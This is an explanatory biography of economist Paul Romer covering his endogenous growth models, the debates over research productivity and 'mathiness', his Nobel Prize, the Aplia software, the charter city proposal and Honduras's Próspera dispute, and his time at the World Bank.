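# Paul Romer: his growth theory, his projects and his career from Chicago to Boston College

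## Education, university posts and the 1986 paper on increasing returns

Paul Romer is an American economist, born in Denver in 1955. In his main work, he argues that living standards keep rising over the long run because people deliberately search for new ideas, and because everybody can use an idea once somebody has found it. He shared the 2018 Nobel Memorial Prize in economics with William Nordhaus of Yale University for this work. He has also founded an education company, promoted a plan for new cities in poor countries and served as chief economist of the World Bank.

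Romer studied mathematics at the University of Chicago and took his bachelor's degree in 1977. Econlib, an online economics library, also lists a Chicago master's degree in economics from 1978. By then he had begun graduate study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and he spent a further year at Queen's University in Kingston, Ontario. He finished his doctorate in economics at Chicago in 1983. José Scheinkman chaired the thesis committee, and Robert Lucas, who won a Nobel Prize of his own in 1995, was also an adviser. Romer had started teaching a year before he finished, and has since worked at six universities:

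- University of Rochester, 1982–88
- University of Chicago, 1988–90
- University of California, Berkeley, 1990–96
- Stanford University, from 1996
- New York University, from 2010 according to Infoplease's *Romer, Paul Michael*, or 2011 according to the University of Chicago (2018)
- Boston College, from autumn 2023

Paul Romer's father, Roy Romer, was governor of Colorado from 1987 to 1999. Earlier, he had left politics for a decade rather than retract his opposition to the Vietnam War. Paul Romer told Carroll Capital, the magazine of Boston College's management school, that he learned from this to change path when staying on it would mean compromising.

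### The gap in Solow's model

When Romer began his doctorate, students learned about growth from a model that Robert Solow of MIT had published in 1956. In the model, an economy produces output from labour and capital (machines, buildings, roads), and people save a fixed share of their income and invest it in more capital. Capital has diminishing returns, so a second computer on the same desk adds less than the first. Each round of investment therefore adds less output than the last, while the cost of replacing worn-out capital rises as the stock grows. Eventually investment only covers replacement, and income per person stops rising.

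Incomes had in fact kept rising for a long time. Solow accounted for this by assuming technological progress that makes workers more productive year after year, but nothing in the model produces that progress. *Integrating nature and knowledge into economics* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2018) describes it as coming out of a "black box". Economists call such growth exogenous because the model takes its source as given. Growth is endogenous when its long-run rate results from choices made inside the model, such as how much research firms do.

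The model also does badly across countries, as *The Origins of Endogenous Growth* (Romer 1994) showed with a short calculation. In 1960 a worker in the Philippines produced about a tenth of what a worker in the United States did. If both countries have the same technology and labour receives about 60% of income, the Filipino worker must have about 0.3% as much capital as an American worker. An extra unit of capital should then yield about thirty times as much in the Philippines as in the United States. For the two countries to grow at the same rate, Americans would have to save a share of income thirty times larger than Filipinos do. The actual American investment share was at most twice as large, yet across the whole sample of countries the poor ones grew no faster than the rich.

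Romer recalled that his early work started from the failure of classical economists such as Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, who had been gloomy about the prospects for growth. Growth had since sped up. In *Increasing Returns and Long-Run Growth* (1986), which came out of his 1983 thesis, *Dynamic Competitive Equilibria with Externalities, Increasing Returns, and Unbounded Growth*, he measured this acceleration using figures from the economic historian Angus Maddison. For each period, he looked only at the country with the highest output per hour worked. Other countries can grow partly by copying, so the leader's growth better indicates how fast the frontier of knowledge is moving.

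| Leading country | Period | Yearly growth of output per hour worked |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 1700–1785 | −0.07% |
| United Kingdom | 1785–1820 | 0.5% |
| United Kingdom | 1820–1890 | 1.4% |
| United States | 1890–1979 | 2.3% |

He then looked for a trend within each of eleven countries by estimating the probability that the later of two randomly chosen decades had faster growth in income per person. A probability of 0.5 would mean no trend. The estimates ranged from 0.58 to 0.81, and the trend was statistically significant at the 5% level in five countries.

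This is decent support, but it relies on the oldest and sparsest data. The American estimate is 0.68 for a series that starts in 1800 but 0.56 for one that starts in 1870, and Romer pointed out that chance could easily produce the lower figure. Charles Jones of Stanford, who reviewed Romer's work after the Nobel Prize, puts American growth at a fairly steady 2% a year for about 150 years (Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*). Growth seems to have sped up mainly during the long transition from the pre-industrial economy to the modern one.

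### How the 1986 model works

Romer instead made knowledge the thing that people accumulate. Firms give up some output today to do research, which adds to their knowledge and so raises what they can produce later. He held everything else fixed, including machines and population, to show that accumulating knowledge could by itself keep an economy growing.

A firm's output in the model depends on its own knowledge and its other inputs, but also on the total knowledge of all firms. The total comes in because a firm cannot perfectly patent what it learns or keep it secret. This is a spillover, a benefit that one person's investment or discovery gives to others who do not pay for it. For his worked examples Romer used a simple formula:

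output = k^a × K^b

Here k is the firm's own knowledge and K is the total. The exponent a is at most 1, and a + b is greater than 1. If, for example, a = 0.5 and b = 0.7, a firm that doubles its own knowledge while the other firms' knowledge stays the same multiplies its output by 2^0.5, or about 1.4, so its own returns diminish. If every firm doubles its knowledge at once, each firm's output rises by a factor of 2^1.2, or about 2.3.

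An economy has increasing returns when doubling all inputs more than doubles output. Romer made the stronger assumption that doubling knowledge alone would more than double output. Kenneth Arrow's 1962 model included spillovers but kept diminishing returns to capital for a given workforce, and in it income per person stops growing if the population does. Romer argued that if additional knowledge became less and less valuable, Newton and Darwin would have found the best ideas and left lesser ones for today's scientists. He thought it more plausible that research always remains worthwhile. His argument relies on intuition, and the growth figures are consistent with his assumption but do not establish it.

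In the 1986 paper, returns increase for the economy as a whole but not for a single firm. If a single firm had increasing returns of its own, the largest firm would have the lowest costs and would tend to take over the market. Because the extra returns lie outside any one firm, many small firms can compete at prices that none of them controls. Each firm takes the total stock of knowledge as given and picks its own research budget, and the economy is in equilibrium when the firms' choices add up to the total they all expected.

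Increasing returns could also make growth accelerate without limit. Romer prevented this by assuming that research has diminishing returns. At any moment, each extra dollar spent on research produces less new knowledge than the last, so knowledge can never grow faster than some maximum rate. He gave nuclear fusion as an example. A country might make fusion work by spending under 1% of national income on it for twenty years, but it probably could not do so by next year, however much it spent.

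### Why firms do too little research

A firm deciding how much research to do counts only its own return. In the formula above, that is a/(a + b) of the return to the whole economy, or about 42% with the illustrative numbers. The other 58% goes to firms that paid nothing for the research. Each firm therefore does too little research, and the economy consumes too much.

Firms cannot fix this among themselves. They would all gain from a pact to do more research, but each would gain more by leaving the research to the others. Even a merger of every existing firm would fail, because new firms could enter and use the knowledge without paying for it. A government can do better by subsidizing research. For this formula, Romer found that the right subsidy is a constant share of research spending, b/(a + b), which is 58% here. The firm then bears 42% of the cost and gets 42% of the benefit, so it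 chooses the amount of research that is best for the whole economy.

Most of the paper analyses an economy without a subsidy, which still grows, but more slowly than it could. Romer did not claim that the subsidised economy described history, since governments had only recently begun to fund research on any significant scale.

In one version of Romer's model, if two countries have identical technology and tastes but one starts with slightly more knowledge, that country grows faster at every date and the income gap widens for ever. If capital and skilled people can move between the countries, the poorer one may shrink as they leave for the richer one. This can also happen to countries that start out equal, if everyone expects one of them to fall behind. These results depend on particular assumptions, including that people are very willing to put off consumption, and Romer warned that this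 kind of model "should not be taken too literally". But they show how completely Solow's prediction that poorer countries catch up depends on diminishing returns.

### The simplest case: output = A × K

If a and b in Romer's formula add up to exactly 1, doubling everyone's knowledge exactly doubles output. That is the borderline between Solow's diminishing returns and Romer's increasing ones, and it gives the simplest model of endogenous growth:

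Y = A × K

Y is output, A is a fixed number and K is capital in a broad sense: Romer's knowledge, or machines, or skills. Each year people invest a share s of output, and a share δ of the capital wears out, so K changes by sY − δK. Divide by K, remember that Y/K always equals A, and the growth rate of the economy is

growth = sA − δ

Suppose A is 0.4 and δ is 5%. With an investment rate of 20%, the economy grows by 0.20 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3% a year. If the investment rate rises to 25%, growth rises permanently to 5%. After fifty years the economy is about 2.6 times as large as it would have been at the lower investment rate.

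In Solow's model the same increase in investment has a much smaller effect. If capital receives a third of income, as is commonly estimated, output per worker ends up about 12% higher than it would have been. Growth speeds up while the economy climbs to that level, then falls back to the rate set by technological progress, whereas in the other model it stays faster.

A weakness of the result is that it requires exactly constant returns. If returns diminish even slightly, growth eventually stops, though Romer noted that this could take a very long time. With even slightly increasing returns, output in the simple equation becomes infinite within a finite number of years. The 1986 paper can allow increasing returns because of its ceiling on research, but this makes the mathematics much harder.

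### The revival of growth research, and the missing piece

The A × K model was older than Romer's work. Jones traces versions of it to the 1940s and 1960s, and Solow examined it in 1956, but few economists had pursued it. In *Perspectives on Growth Theory* (1994), Solow credited the "wildfire revival" of the field to Romer's 1986 article and a 1988 article by Lucas, based on lectures Lucas gave in 1985. In Lucas's model the spillovers come from human capital, meaning people's skills and education.

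Jones counted the papers on economic growth that have more than 1,000 citations. He found 49 from 1973 to 1983 and 266 from 1986 to 1996. Romer and Lucas were only partly responsible for the increase, because new data arrived at the same time, including comparable income figures for more than 100 countries back to 1950.

Much of the new work was a debate over whether poor countries were catching up, and Solow's model was harder to reject than the Philippine example suggests. In 1992, Gregory Mankiw, David Romer (no relation) and David Weil showed that it fits the data far better if schooling counts as a second kind of capital. Instead of a thirtyfold difference in investment, the model then needs only about a threefold one, which is roughly what the data show. Paul Romer granted that such figures could not force anyone to give up Solow's model. He put more weight on a fact Lucas had stressed,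 that skilled people move to places where skills are already plentiful. If every country had the same technology, they would move to places where skills are scarce.

By then he had also found a serious fault in his own 1986 paper. Knowledge is nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use it at once without using it up, like a recipe. A firm that wants to double its output can build a second factory and run both from the same blueprint. A firm with its own stock of knowledge therefore has increasing returns after all, since doubling its factories, workers and knowledge would more than double its output. If it pays capital and labour what they contribute, it has no revenue left to pay for the research. The 1986 model avoids this problem only because Romer treated a firm's research results like a machine, as if the second factory needed a second copy. He later called this a "sleight of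 hand".

As a result, the paper has no good account of why a firm would pay for a discovery that others can use. In practice, many discoveries are partly excludable: their owners can use patents or secrecy to keep others from using them for a time, and can charge more than they cost to supply. Charging more takes some monopoly power, which is absent from both Romer's 1986 model and Lucas's. Romer added monopoly power in a 1987 model without spillovers and a 1990 model with them. In 1994 he wrote that, looking back, his greatest satisfaction was that he had been able to let go of his first models, which were built on spillovers alone.

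## The 1990 model of technological change, its critics and the Nobel Prize

Romer's best-known paper, *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), opens with the three claims behind the model that replaced his early ones. The first is that better instructions for combining raw materials drive economic growth. The second is that people produce many of these instructions because they expect to profit from them. The third is that once somebody has worked out a set of instructions, using it again costs nothing extra. Romer showed that accepting all three means giving up perfect competition, the standard assumption that firms take market prices as given.

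### Ideas are nonrival and partly excludable

According to Jones, oral rehydration therapy is one of Romer's favourite examples of an idea. Millions of children in poor countries used to die of diarrhoea, partly because parents responded by withholding fluids. Water mixed with a little sugar and a few cheap salts in the right proportions rehydrates the child. Any number of parents can use this recipe at once, even though two children cannot drink the same glass of the solution.

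Nonrivalry is a fact about the good itself. Excludability also depends on the law and on technology such as encryption, so the two properties can come in any combination. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gave these examples:

| | Others are easy to exclude | Others are hard to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Rival | A television, a can of soft drink | Fish in the deep oceans |
| Nonrival | A coded satellite broadcast, a secret soft drink recipe | The Pythagorean theorem, basic research |

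Romer's model separates human capital from ideas because skills are rival goods. A person who can add can use that skill in only one place at a time, training a second person costs as much as training the first, and the skill is lost when its owner dies. A design can be copied for almost nothing and used after its inventor's death, so only ideas can accumulate without limit in the model.

### Why perfect competition fails

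If output = A × L, where A is the stock of ideas and L is the number of workers, doubling the workers doubles output, because the new workers can use the existing ideas. Doubling the ideas as well quadruples it. Romer's example was a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive. To make twice as many drives, it only needs a second factory and a second workforce. If it had also spent twice as long on the design and come up with a 30-megabyte drive, it would produce three times as much storage.

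In a perfectly competitive market, a worker's wage equals what one more worker would add to output, which here is A. Total wages are then A × L, which is all of output, so nothing is left to pay whoever came up with the ideas. Similarly, a firm that sold disk drives for what it costs to make one more would cover its wages and the interest on its factory, but not the 10,000 hours of design work.

Other economists had seen parts of this problem. Kenneth Arrow observed in 1962 that information should be free, since passing it on costs nothing, but that nobody would then have a reason to produce it. In his growth model of the same year, knowledge is a by-product of investment, not of deliberate research. Karl Shell assumed in the 1960s that the government pays for research. In 1973 he made much the same argument about wages using up output. However, he assumed a single monopolist, which is hard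 to apply to a whole economy, and his model did not produce steady growth.

William Nordhaus came close to Romer's model in 1969. In Nordhaus's model, inventors hold temporary monopolies through patents, and the economy grows steadily. But he did not derive increasing returns from the nonrivalry of knowledge, and the model's growth rate depended on population growth, which looked like a limitation in 1990. Jones found only 297 citations of Nordhaus's article as of January 2019.

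### How patents pay for research

In Romer's model, researchers design new kinds of machine. A manufacturer buys the patent on a design and rents the machines to firms that make consumer goods. Because the patent gives it a monopoly on that machine, it can charge more than the machine costs to produce.

Manufacturers bid against each other for each patent until its price equals the present value of the profit it will bring. They therefore break even, and the profit goes to the researchers. Skilled people move between research and manufacturing until both pay the same. Higher interest rates draw people out of research, because the cost of a design comes now and the profits come later.

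A patent gives its owner control over only part of an idea's value. The inventor of a widget can stop others from making widgets, but not from reading the patent application and learning something that helps them design a "wodget". The idea is therefore only partly excludable. This is one reason the market produces too little research, since the price of a patent does not include the help it gives to later inventors.

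The other reason is the mark-up. If machines account for a third of the cost of final output, the paper's formulas put the rental price at three times the cost of supplying the machine, and the patent owner captures only a third of what the design adds to production. A mark-up that large is unrealistic, but the point does not depend on its size.

Romer concluded that governments should subsidise research or, if they cannot target it, the education of people who could do it. A subsidy for buying machines is a poor substitute. In his 1986 model, such a subsidy would have raised growth, because he assumed that knowledge and machines increased together. In the 1990 model, it raises the return to skilled work in manufacturing as much as in research, so workers do not move into research. With slightly different formulas, the subsidy could reduce research.

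### The idea production function

The growth rate comes from the equation for how many new ideas a given research effort yields:

dA/dt = θ × H_A × A

The left side is the number of new ideas per year, H_A is the human capital in research, and θ is a number for how productive research is. The stock of ideas A appears on the right because researchers build on earlier discoveries. An engineer today may have no more schooling than one a century ago, but has a century of additional solutions to draw on. Divide both sides by A, and write H_A as a share s of all human capital H:

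growth = θ × s × H

If θ × H is 0.2 and 10% of human capital is in research, the economy grows by 2% a year. If the share rises to 15%, growth rises permanently to 3%. Output drops at first, because fewer people are making goods, but after fifty years the economy is about one and a half times as large as it would otherwise have been.

In the model, growth also rises with H, the stock of human capital. If two identical countries fully integrate their economies, growth in both more than doubles, because the pool of skilled people doubles and a larger share of it works in research. Romer used this to argue that a large population is no substitute for trade, because the number of skilled people connected to each other matters more than the number of inhabitants. A country with too little human capital may do no research and not grow at all.

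### Research effort rose, but growth did not

Jones raised the main objection in 1995. Romer's model implies that growth is proportional to the number of researchers. Rich countries employed ever more researchers over the 20th century, so their growth should have accelerated strongly, but American growth stayed at about 2% a year.

Romer acknowledged in 1990 that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result" of the model. It follows from assuming that new ideas are produced in exact proportion to the existing stock. He made that assumption partly for convenience and partly because he saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were shrinking. He said that only data could settle the matter.

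*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) is the fullest test of Romer's equation, which implies that research productivity, the growth rate divided by research effort, should be constant. Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured effort as research spending divided by the wage of highly skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could hire. They calculated research productivity for computer chips, crops, medicine, individual firms and the American economy as a whole.

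For decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a regularity known as Moore's law. Maintaining that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s. Research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41 over the same period, or about 5% a year, so it halves roughly every 13 years.

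Some evidence from much longer periods supports Romer. Michael Kremer found in 1993 that growth sped up over thousands of years as world population increased. But the equation fails for the modern economies it was meant to describe.

Jones also objected on theoretical grounds. If a constant number of researchers can make knowledge grow at a constant rate, then incomes keep rising even if knowledge is rival, like a machine. This convenient assumption produced growth without nonrivalry, which was Romer's real discovery.

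### The repaired model

Jones's repair is to let ideas become harder to find as the stock grows:

(dA/dt) ÷ A = θ × L_A × A^(−β)

L_A is the number of researchers. With β = 0 this is Romer's equation. With β = 1, each doubling of A halves the growth that a given number of researchers can produce, and with β = 3 it cuts that growth to an eighth. Estimates of β are about a quarter for chips, 1 for individual firms and 3 for the whole economy.

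For ideas to grow at a steady rate, the number of researchers has to grow β times as fast as the stock of ideas. The share of people in research can rise for a while, but not beyond 100%, so in the long run the number of researchers grows only as fast as the population. Therefore:

long-run growth in ideas = population growth ÷ β

With β = 3 and research effort growing by 4% a year, ideas grow by about 1.3% a year. If growth in effort eventually slows to a population growth rate of 1%, growth in ideas falls to a third of a percent a year.

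A research subsidy therefore speeds up growth only for a time, after which growth returns to its old rate. If the share of people in research again rises from 10% to 15%, and β = 3, the stock of ideas ends up about 14% larger than it would have been. Output per person ends up about 8% higher, after allowing for the people who no longer make goods, which is a worthwhile gain but much smaller than a permanent extra percentage point of growth.

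The revised model keeps nonrivalry and depends on it. If the population and the number of machines both grow by 1%, each worker has as many machines as before, but if the stock of ideas grows by 1%, every worker can use all the new ideas, so income per person rises.

Jones's result is close to the one Nordhaus reached in 1969, and economists still argue about it. It suggests that growth would fade if the world's population stopped growing, unless something else made research easier. It does not mean that Germany should be richer than Luxembourg, because ideas cross borders.

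### Recent evidence on research productivity

Several newer studies dispute that ideas are what limits growth. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tracked the patents of all American firms over 45 years. They found that patents per unit of research input have increased. The link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth has stayed fairly steady, while the part of firms' growth that patents do not account for has declined.

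The findings of Bloom's and Fort's teams can both be true because the teams measured ideas differently. Bloom's team measured ideas by the growth they bring, while Fort's team counted patents, which may represent less of an advance than they did 45 years ago. Neither finding supports Romer's equation, in which more research has to bring faster growth.

In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) found that the returns to research in American manufacturing rose sharply between 1976 and 2018. They also inferred that research results become obsolete faster and that technological rivalry between firms has increased. These changes may explain why good returns for individual firms have not added up to faster growth, since one firm's gain is partly another's loss. Romer excluded this possibility in 1990 by assuming that a new machine never replaces an old one.

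Ganguli, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Spreading Out Across Expanding Idea Space*, accept that American research productivity has fallen. In their calibrated model, about 40% of the decline comes from inventors moving into new areas further from one another, which makes their inventions harder for others to absorb. Romer's constant θ has few defenders left, though I expect economists to dispute the size of the decline for some time.

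### The "mathiness" dispute

Romer stayed on good terms with Jones despite their disagreement, and the two wrote a paper together in 2010. He quarrelled instead with economists who kept perfect competition in their growth models. In a May 2015 blog post, he compared the two camps to astronomers disagreeing over whether the Earth or the Sun was at the centre, and complained that after more than twenty years neither side seemed to care about settling the question.

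Against the other camp, Romer repeated his argument from 1990. If no firm can earn anything from an idea, nobody has a reason to look for one or help it spread, and discoveries have to happen by accident. He added that some of his opponents were defending their position with "mathiness", his word for mathematics whose symbols are only loosely tied to the verbal claims.

The clearest example in Romer's *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* is a 2010 paper by Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott, who added an input called "location" to the production formula. Location has no unit of measurement and corresponds to nothing observable. McGrattan and Prescott simply stated that a country's supply of it is proportional to its population. Romer asked whether another 70-year-old pensioner would then increase output by as much as another five-year-old, and by what mechanism.

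He also criticised Robert Lucas, his former adviser, and Benjamin Moll. They had described two versions of an economy as observationally equivalent because both eventually reach the same growth rate. But in one version, reaching that rate can take arbitrarily long, and anyone measuring growth before then would find almost none. Romer had told them about the problem before publication, but they left the passage in.

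In *paul romer on mathiness* (2015), the economics blogger Noah Smith partly defended the economists Romer had accused of mathiness. He pointed out that Solow's model leaves a large unexplained residual, A, and doubted that anyone can really measure human capital either. He saw no great difference between these and "location". Romer replied in *Ed Prescott is No Robert Solow, No Gary Becker* that Solow's mathematics had made economists use the word "capital" more precisely, and that Gary Becker's theory of human capital had immediate implications for measurement.

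Romer's argument is stronger on "location", because economists can at least count years of schooling and compare the wages that go with them. But Smith was right about A. The disagreement over whether to count ideas by patents or by growth shows that the problem also affects Romer's own theory.

In 2016 Romer extended the attack to the study of booms and recessions, arguing in *The Trouble with Macroeconomics* that the field had been going backwards for three decades. In leading models, he said, recessions resulted from imaginary shocks rather than from anything people did. He compared these shocks to phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed burning things released. He also accused macroeconomists of hiding doubtful assumptions inside complicated models, and of deferring to Lucas, Prescott and Thomas Sargent when the facts contradicted them. His main counterexample was the deep American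 recession of the early 1980s, which came after the central bank deliberately raised interest rates.

### The 2018 Nobel Prize

On 8 October 2018 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded Romer the economics prize "for integrating technological innovations into long-run macroeconomic analysis". He shared the 9 million kronor equally with Nordhaus, who won for bringing climate change into the same kind of analysis. In *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2018* (2018), the academy credited Romer's 1990 paper with laying the foundation of endogenous growth theory.

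Many people found the pairing odd, since Nordhaus received his share for his climate models and not for his 1969 paper on patents. The committee reasoned that both men had extended Solow's model with worldwide, long-lasting spillovers. An inventor collects only part of the benefit from a new idea, which can help people anywhere, now or later, and whoever emits a tonne of carbon dioxide bears only a tiny part of the damage it does worldwide. Markets therefore produce too few ideas and too much carbon dioxide, and governments can respond with research subsidies and carbon taxes. Romer gave his prize lecture, *On the Possibility of Progress*, that December.

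In 2025 the academy again awarded the prize for work on growth. Half went to Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who studied why sustained growth began, and half to Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt. In the model that Aghion and Howitt published in 1992, a new product drives an older one off the market and takes over its profits. Romer had left out this obsolescence. Because of it, a market can produce too much research as well as too little.

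## Aplia, charter cities and the World Bank

Romer published the paper behind his Nobel Prize before he turned 35. Around 2001 he left academic economics to run a company, and he has since spent much of his time on practical projects. He says he left because the journals were no longer open to his argument. But Michael Kremer, whose evidence on population and growth supported Romer's model, says economists quickly and widely appreciated the work. Jones's explanation is that Romer "didn't play the academic game".

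The boom in growth research after 1986 supports Kremer. But economists could cite Romer's papers and still ignore the conclusion he cared about most. Many kept publishing growth models with perfect competition, which he later criticized in his complaint about mathiness.

### Aplia

Romer noticed that students in introductory economics courses often skipped their homework. Even when they did it, lecturers with very large classes could give them little feedback. He thought software could solve both problems, according to a Science magazine article excerpted in NYU Stern's *Professor Paul Romer on entrepreneurship and founding Aplia, an education software company*. He founded Aplia in 2000, or in 2001 according to the *About* page of his website.

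Lecturers used Aplia to assign frequent online problem sets. The software marked each answer at once, explained the mistakes and recorded the result, so students could not easily skip the work and lecturers did not have to grade it. Aplia also ran group experiments that simulated markets. In a typical market experiment, each buyer has a private maximum price and each seller has a private cost. After a few rounds of bidding, the price usually settles close to where the supply and demand curves cross, so students see the result before the lecturer explains it.

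The textbook publisher Thomson Learning (2007) announced in February 2007 that it was buying Aplia, and soon afterwards renamed itself Cengage Learning. According to the Marron Institute at New York University (NYU), students have submitted more than 2.4 billion answers through Aplia. There is less evidence on how much they learned. In a company survey reported in PR Newswire's *Aplia's One Billion Milestone Represents Millions of Engaged Students*, 88% of instructors said Aplia improved student performance, but they had all chosen to use it. According to Econlib, some professors complained that students got less practice at drawing supply and demand curves by hand.

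### The charter city proposal

In a TED talk in July 2009, Romer proposed that poor countries should let new cities start with new rules. He treated rules as ideas about how people deal with each other, just as technologies are ideas about how to rearrange objects. Rules are nonrival too, so a poor country could in principle copy good ones for free, but people who benefit from the existing rules resist any change.

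Romer's example was a photograph of African students doing their homework under the street lights at an airport because they had no electricity at home. The government kept the price of power so low that the electricity company had neither the money nor a reason to connect new customers. Raising the price would have angered everyone who already had cheap power.

A new city on largely empty land avoids this conflict, because nobody there has an old privilege to defend. Its founders write the rules into a charter before the first residents arrive. Romer took the name from the charter William Penn wrote for Pennsylvania. His plan has three parties:

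- The host country provides the land and agrees that the charter will apply there.
- The residents choose to move in, from the host country or elsewhere, and can leave again.
- The guarantor, a country that people already trust to govern well, enforces the charter through the courts and the administration.

Romer's model for charter cities was Hong Kong, where Britain supplied the rules and millions of people from mainland China moved to live under them. From 1980 China copied parts of the system in special economic zones, starting with Shenzhen, just across the border. Romer said that through Hong Kong, Britain had done "more to reduce world poverty than all the aid programs" of the previous century. This gives Hong Kong too much credit, since China's early reforms also let farming families sell part of their harvest, a change that was not modeled on Hong Kong.

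### Objections and replies

Critics called the plan colonialism, because a rich country would govern part of a poor one. Romer answered that colonialism was wrong because it relied on coercion, as when Britain took Hong Kong by war. In a charter city, the host government offers the land and every resident chooses to come. His answer is reasonable if the land is empty and the government represents its people. Both conditions later became points of dispute in Honduras.

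Another objection is that the residents would have no vote, at least at first. Romer replied that people could choose whether to move there and whether to stay, and that the administrators would answer to voters in the guarantor country, as Hong Kong's governors answered to London. He added that elections could come later. But leaving becomes harder once a family has a home, jobs and a school in the city, and poor families have the fewest places to go.

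The host could also break its promise once the city became rich. Romer proposed to deter this with a treaty between the host and the guarantor. Hong Kong shows the limits of such a treaty. China promised Britain in 1984 that the territory would keep its own system for fifty years after the 1997 handover. When China imposed a national security law there in 2020, Britain called it a breach of the treaty but could not reverse it.

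### Madagascar and Honduras

Romer was looking for a country to host a charter city before he gave the TED talk. In 2008 he discussed the idea with Marc Ravalomanana, the president of Madagascar, who was interested. At the same time, the South Korean company Daewoo Logistics was negotiating a 99-year lease on 1.3 million hectares of Malagasy farmland. Public anger over the lease fed protests against the president, and he lost power in March 2009. After that, a new government was unlikely to offer land to foreigners, and the plan went no further.

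Honduras came much closer. After a coup in 2009, aides to the new president, Porfirio Lobo, saw the TED talk and contacted Romer. In 2011 the Honduran Congress changed the constitution to allow "special development regions" with their own laws and courts. No foreign government had agreed to act as guarantor, so the plan relied instead on a transparency commission of respected outsiders, chaired by Romer, to supervise the officials who ran the regions.

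The commission was supposed to make the government's promises believable, but it never gained legal standing because the government did not publish the decree appointing its members. In September 2012 Romer learned that the responsible agency had signed an agreement with private developers without involving the commission. Officials would not let him see the agreement, and he and the other members left the project.

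Hondurans were also fighting the plan in court. They filed more than 50 constitutional challenges, according to Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), a Spanish report sympathetic to the opponents. In October 2012 the Supreme Court struck down the regions for violating national sovereignty and the form of government. In December Congress removed the four judges of the constitutional chamber who had ruled against the plan. In January 2013 it changed the constitution again to create very similar zones. Romer had no part in the new zones, which were called Zones for Employment and Economic Development (ZEDEs in Spanish).

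### Próspera

The best-known of these zones is Próspera, on the Caribbean island of Roatán. The American company Honduras Próspera Inc. applied to create it in 2017 and later added land at La Ceiba on the mainland. In its *Claimants' Memorial* (2025), its main submission in a legal case against Honduras, the company says it planned to make money by charging residents for "governance-as-a-service" and by developing land and selling it at a profit. It says it raised more than $166 million. Tercera Información lists venture funds led by people such as Peter Thiel and Sam Altman among the project's backers.

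People often call Próspera a charter city, and it shares Romer's idea of a place with its own rules that people choose to join, but its organisation is very different.

| | Romer's proposal | Próspera |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The host government, by agreement with another government | A private company, with approval from Honduras |
| Who supervises it | A guarantor country | A committee whose members the Honduran president appointed |
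| Who profits from governing | Nobody | The company, through fees |
| What backs the rules | The guarantor's courts and administration | Stability agreements and investment treaties |

The zones became a major issue in the 2021 election. Xiomara Castro won the presidency after promising to abolish them, and in April 2022 Congress repealed the law on ZEDEs. It also voted to remove them from the constitution, but never completed the removal. On 20 September 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the whole system had been unconstitutional from the start. The company calls this court "stacked" and points out that earlier judges had upheld the zones. The earlier court's independence was also open to question, since Congress had replaced four judges just before it created the ZEDEs.

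In December 2022 the company took Honduras to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), an arbitration body in the World Bank Group. Its case relies partly on a treaty between Honduras and Kuwait that guaranteed investors in the zones fifty years of legal stability. The company argues that the ZEDE law and a trade agreement with the United States entitle it to treatment as good as Kuwaiti investors get.

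Many reports put the claim at almost $11 billion. IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026) still gave $10.8 billion. In its October 2025 submission, the company asks for $1.63 billion, the difference between an expected value of $1.69 billion and an actual value of about $64 million. It also asks for $1 million in moral damages. The submission gives $10.6 billion as the average "intrinsic value" of the whole business plan if it had gone ahead.

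The tribunal has rejected one preliminary objection from Honduras. In ICSID's *Procedural Order No 6* (2026), issued in March, it also refused to consider its jurisdiction in a separate first phase. It will consider Honduras's jurisdictional objections together with the merits. One of these objections is that the founders did not set up Próspera in accordance with the ZEDE law.

Honduras left ICSID in 2024 under Castro. Her successor, Nasry Asfura, signed the convention again in March 2026, and membership took effect on 16 August (Mason, 2026, *Honduras Returns to the World Bank's Arbitration Court*). Rejoining did not restore the zones, which *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (Cruz, 2026) described in September as still legally void.

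Próspera nevertheless continues to operate. In September 2026 it swore in a "civil prosecutor", and the Honduran attorney general's office responded with a criminal complaint against two men for treason and usurping public functions. Quintero (2026) reported in *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera* that the office considers every appointment made under the ZEDE system invalid. A day later Próspera proposed talks, according to El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026).

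Investment treaties therefore fill part of the guarantor's role, but they mainly protect the company. If Honduras loses, it may have to pay damages or restore the company's rights. A resident with a complaint about how Próspera governs has no similar outside protection, a large gap compared with Romer's plan.

### Planning for urban expansion

At NYU, Romer turned to existing cities. As founding director of the Marron Institute of Urban Management, he worked on preparing fast-growing cities for expansion. The planner Shlomo Angel led much of this work, including projects in Ethiopia and Colombia.

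Under this method, a city estimates how much land it will need over the next few decades, secures the routes for a grid of main roads through that land, and sets aside some open space. It can leave most other decisions until people arrive. Buying the routes early avoids the slow and expensive work of moving houses to make room for a road. One precedent is New York's 1811 plan, which laid out Manhattan's street grid while most of the island was still farmland. The approach needs no foreign guarantor or special legal status, so it avoids the main political problems of charter cities, but it leaves a country's bad laws as they are.

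### Conflict at the World Bank

Romer became chief economist of the World Bank in October 2016. The job included running its research department of several hundred people, and he soon clashed with them over writing. He wanted shorter emails and presentations, and reports with a clear message. In a 2015 study of the Bank's annual reports, the literary scholar Franco Moretti and the historian Dominique Pestre had found that the word "and" was becoming much more common. Romer told staff that he would not approve the Bank's main yearly report, the World Development Report, if "and" made up more than 2.6% of its words.

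That allows about one "and" in every 38 words. The limit was meant to discourage reports that recommend better schools and roads and courts and tax offices, which don't help a government decide what to do first. Counting "and" is a crude test, since a writer can pass it by replacing the word with commas.

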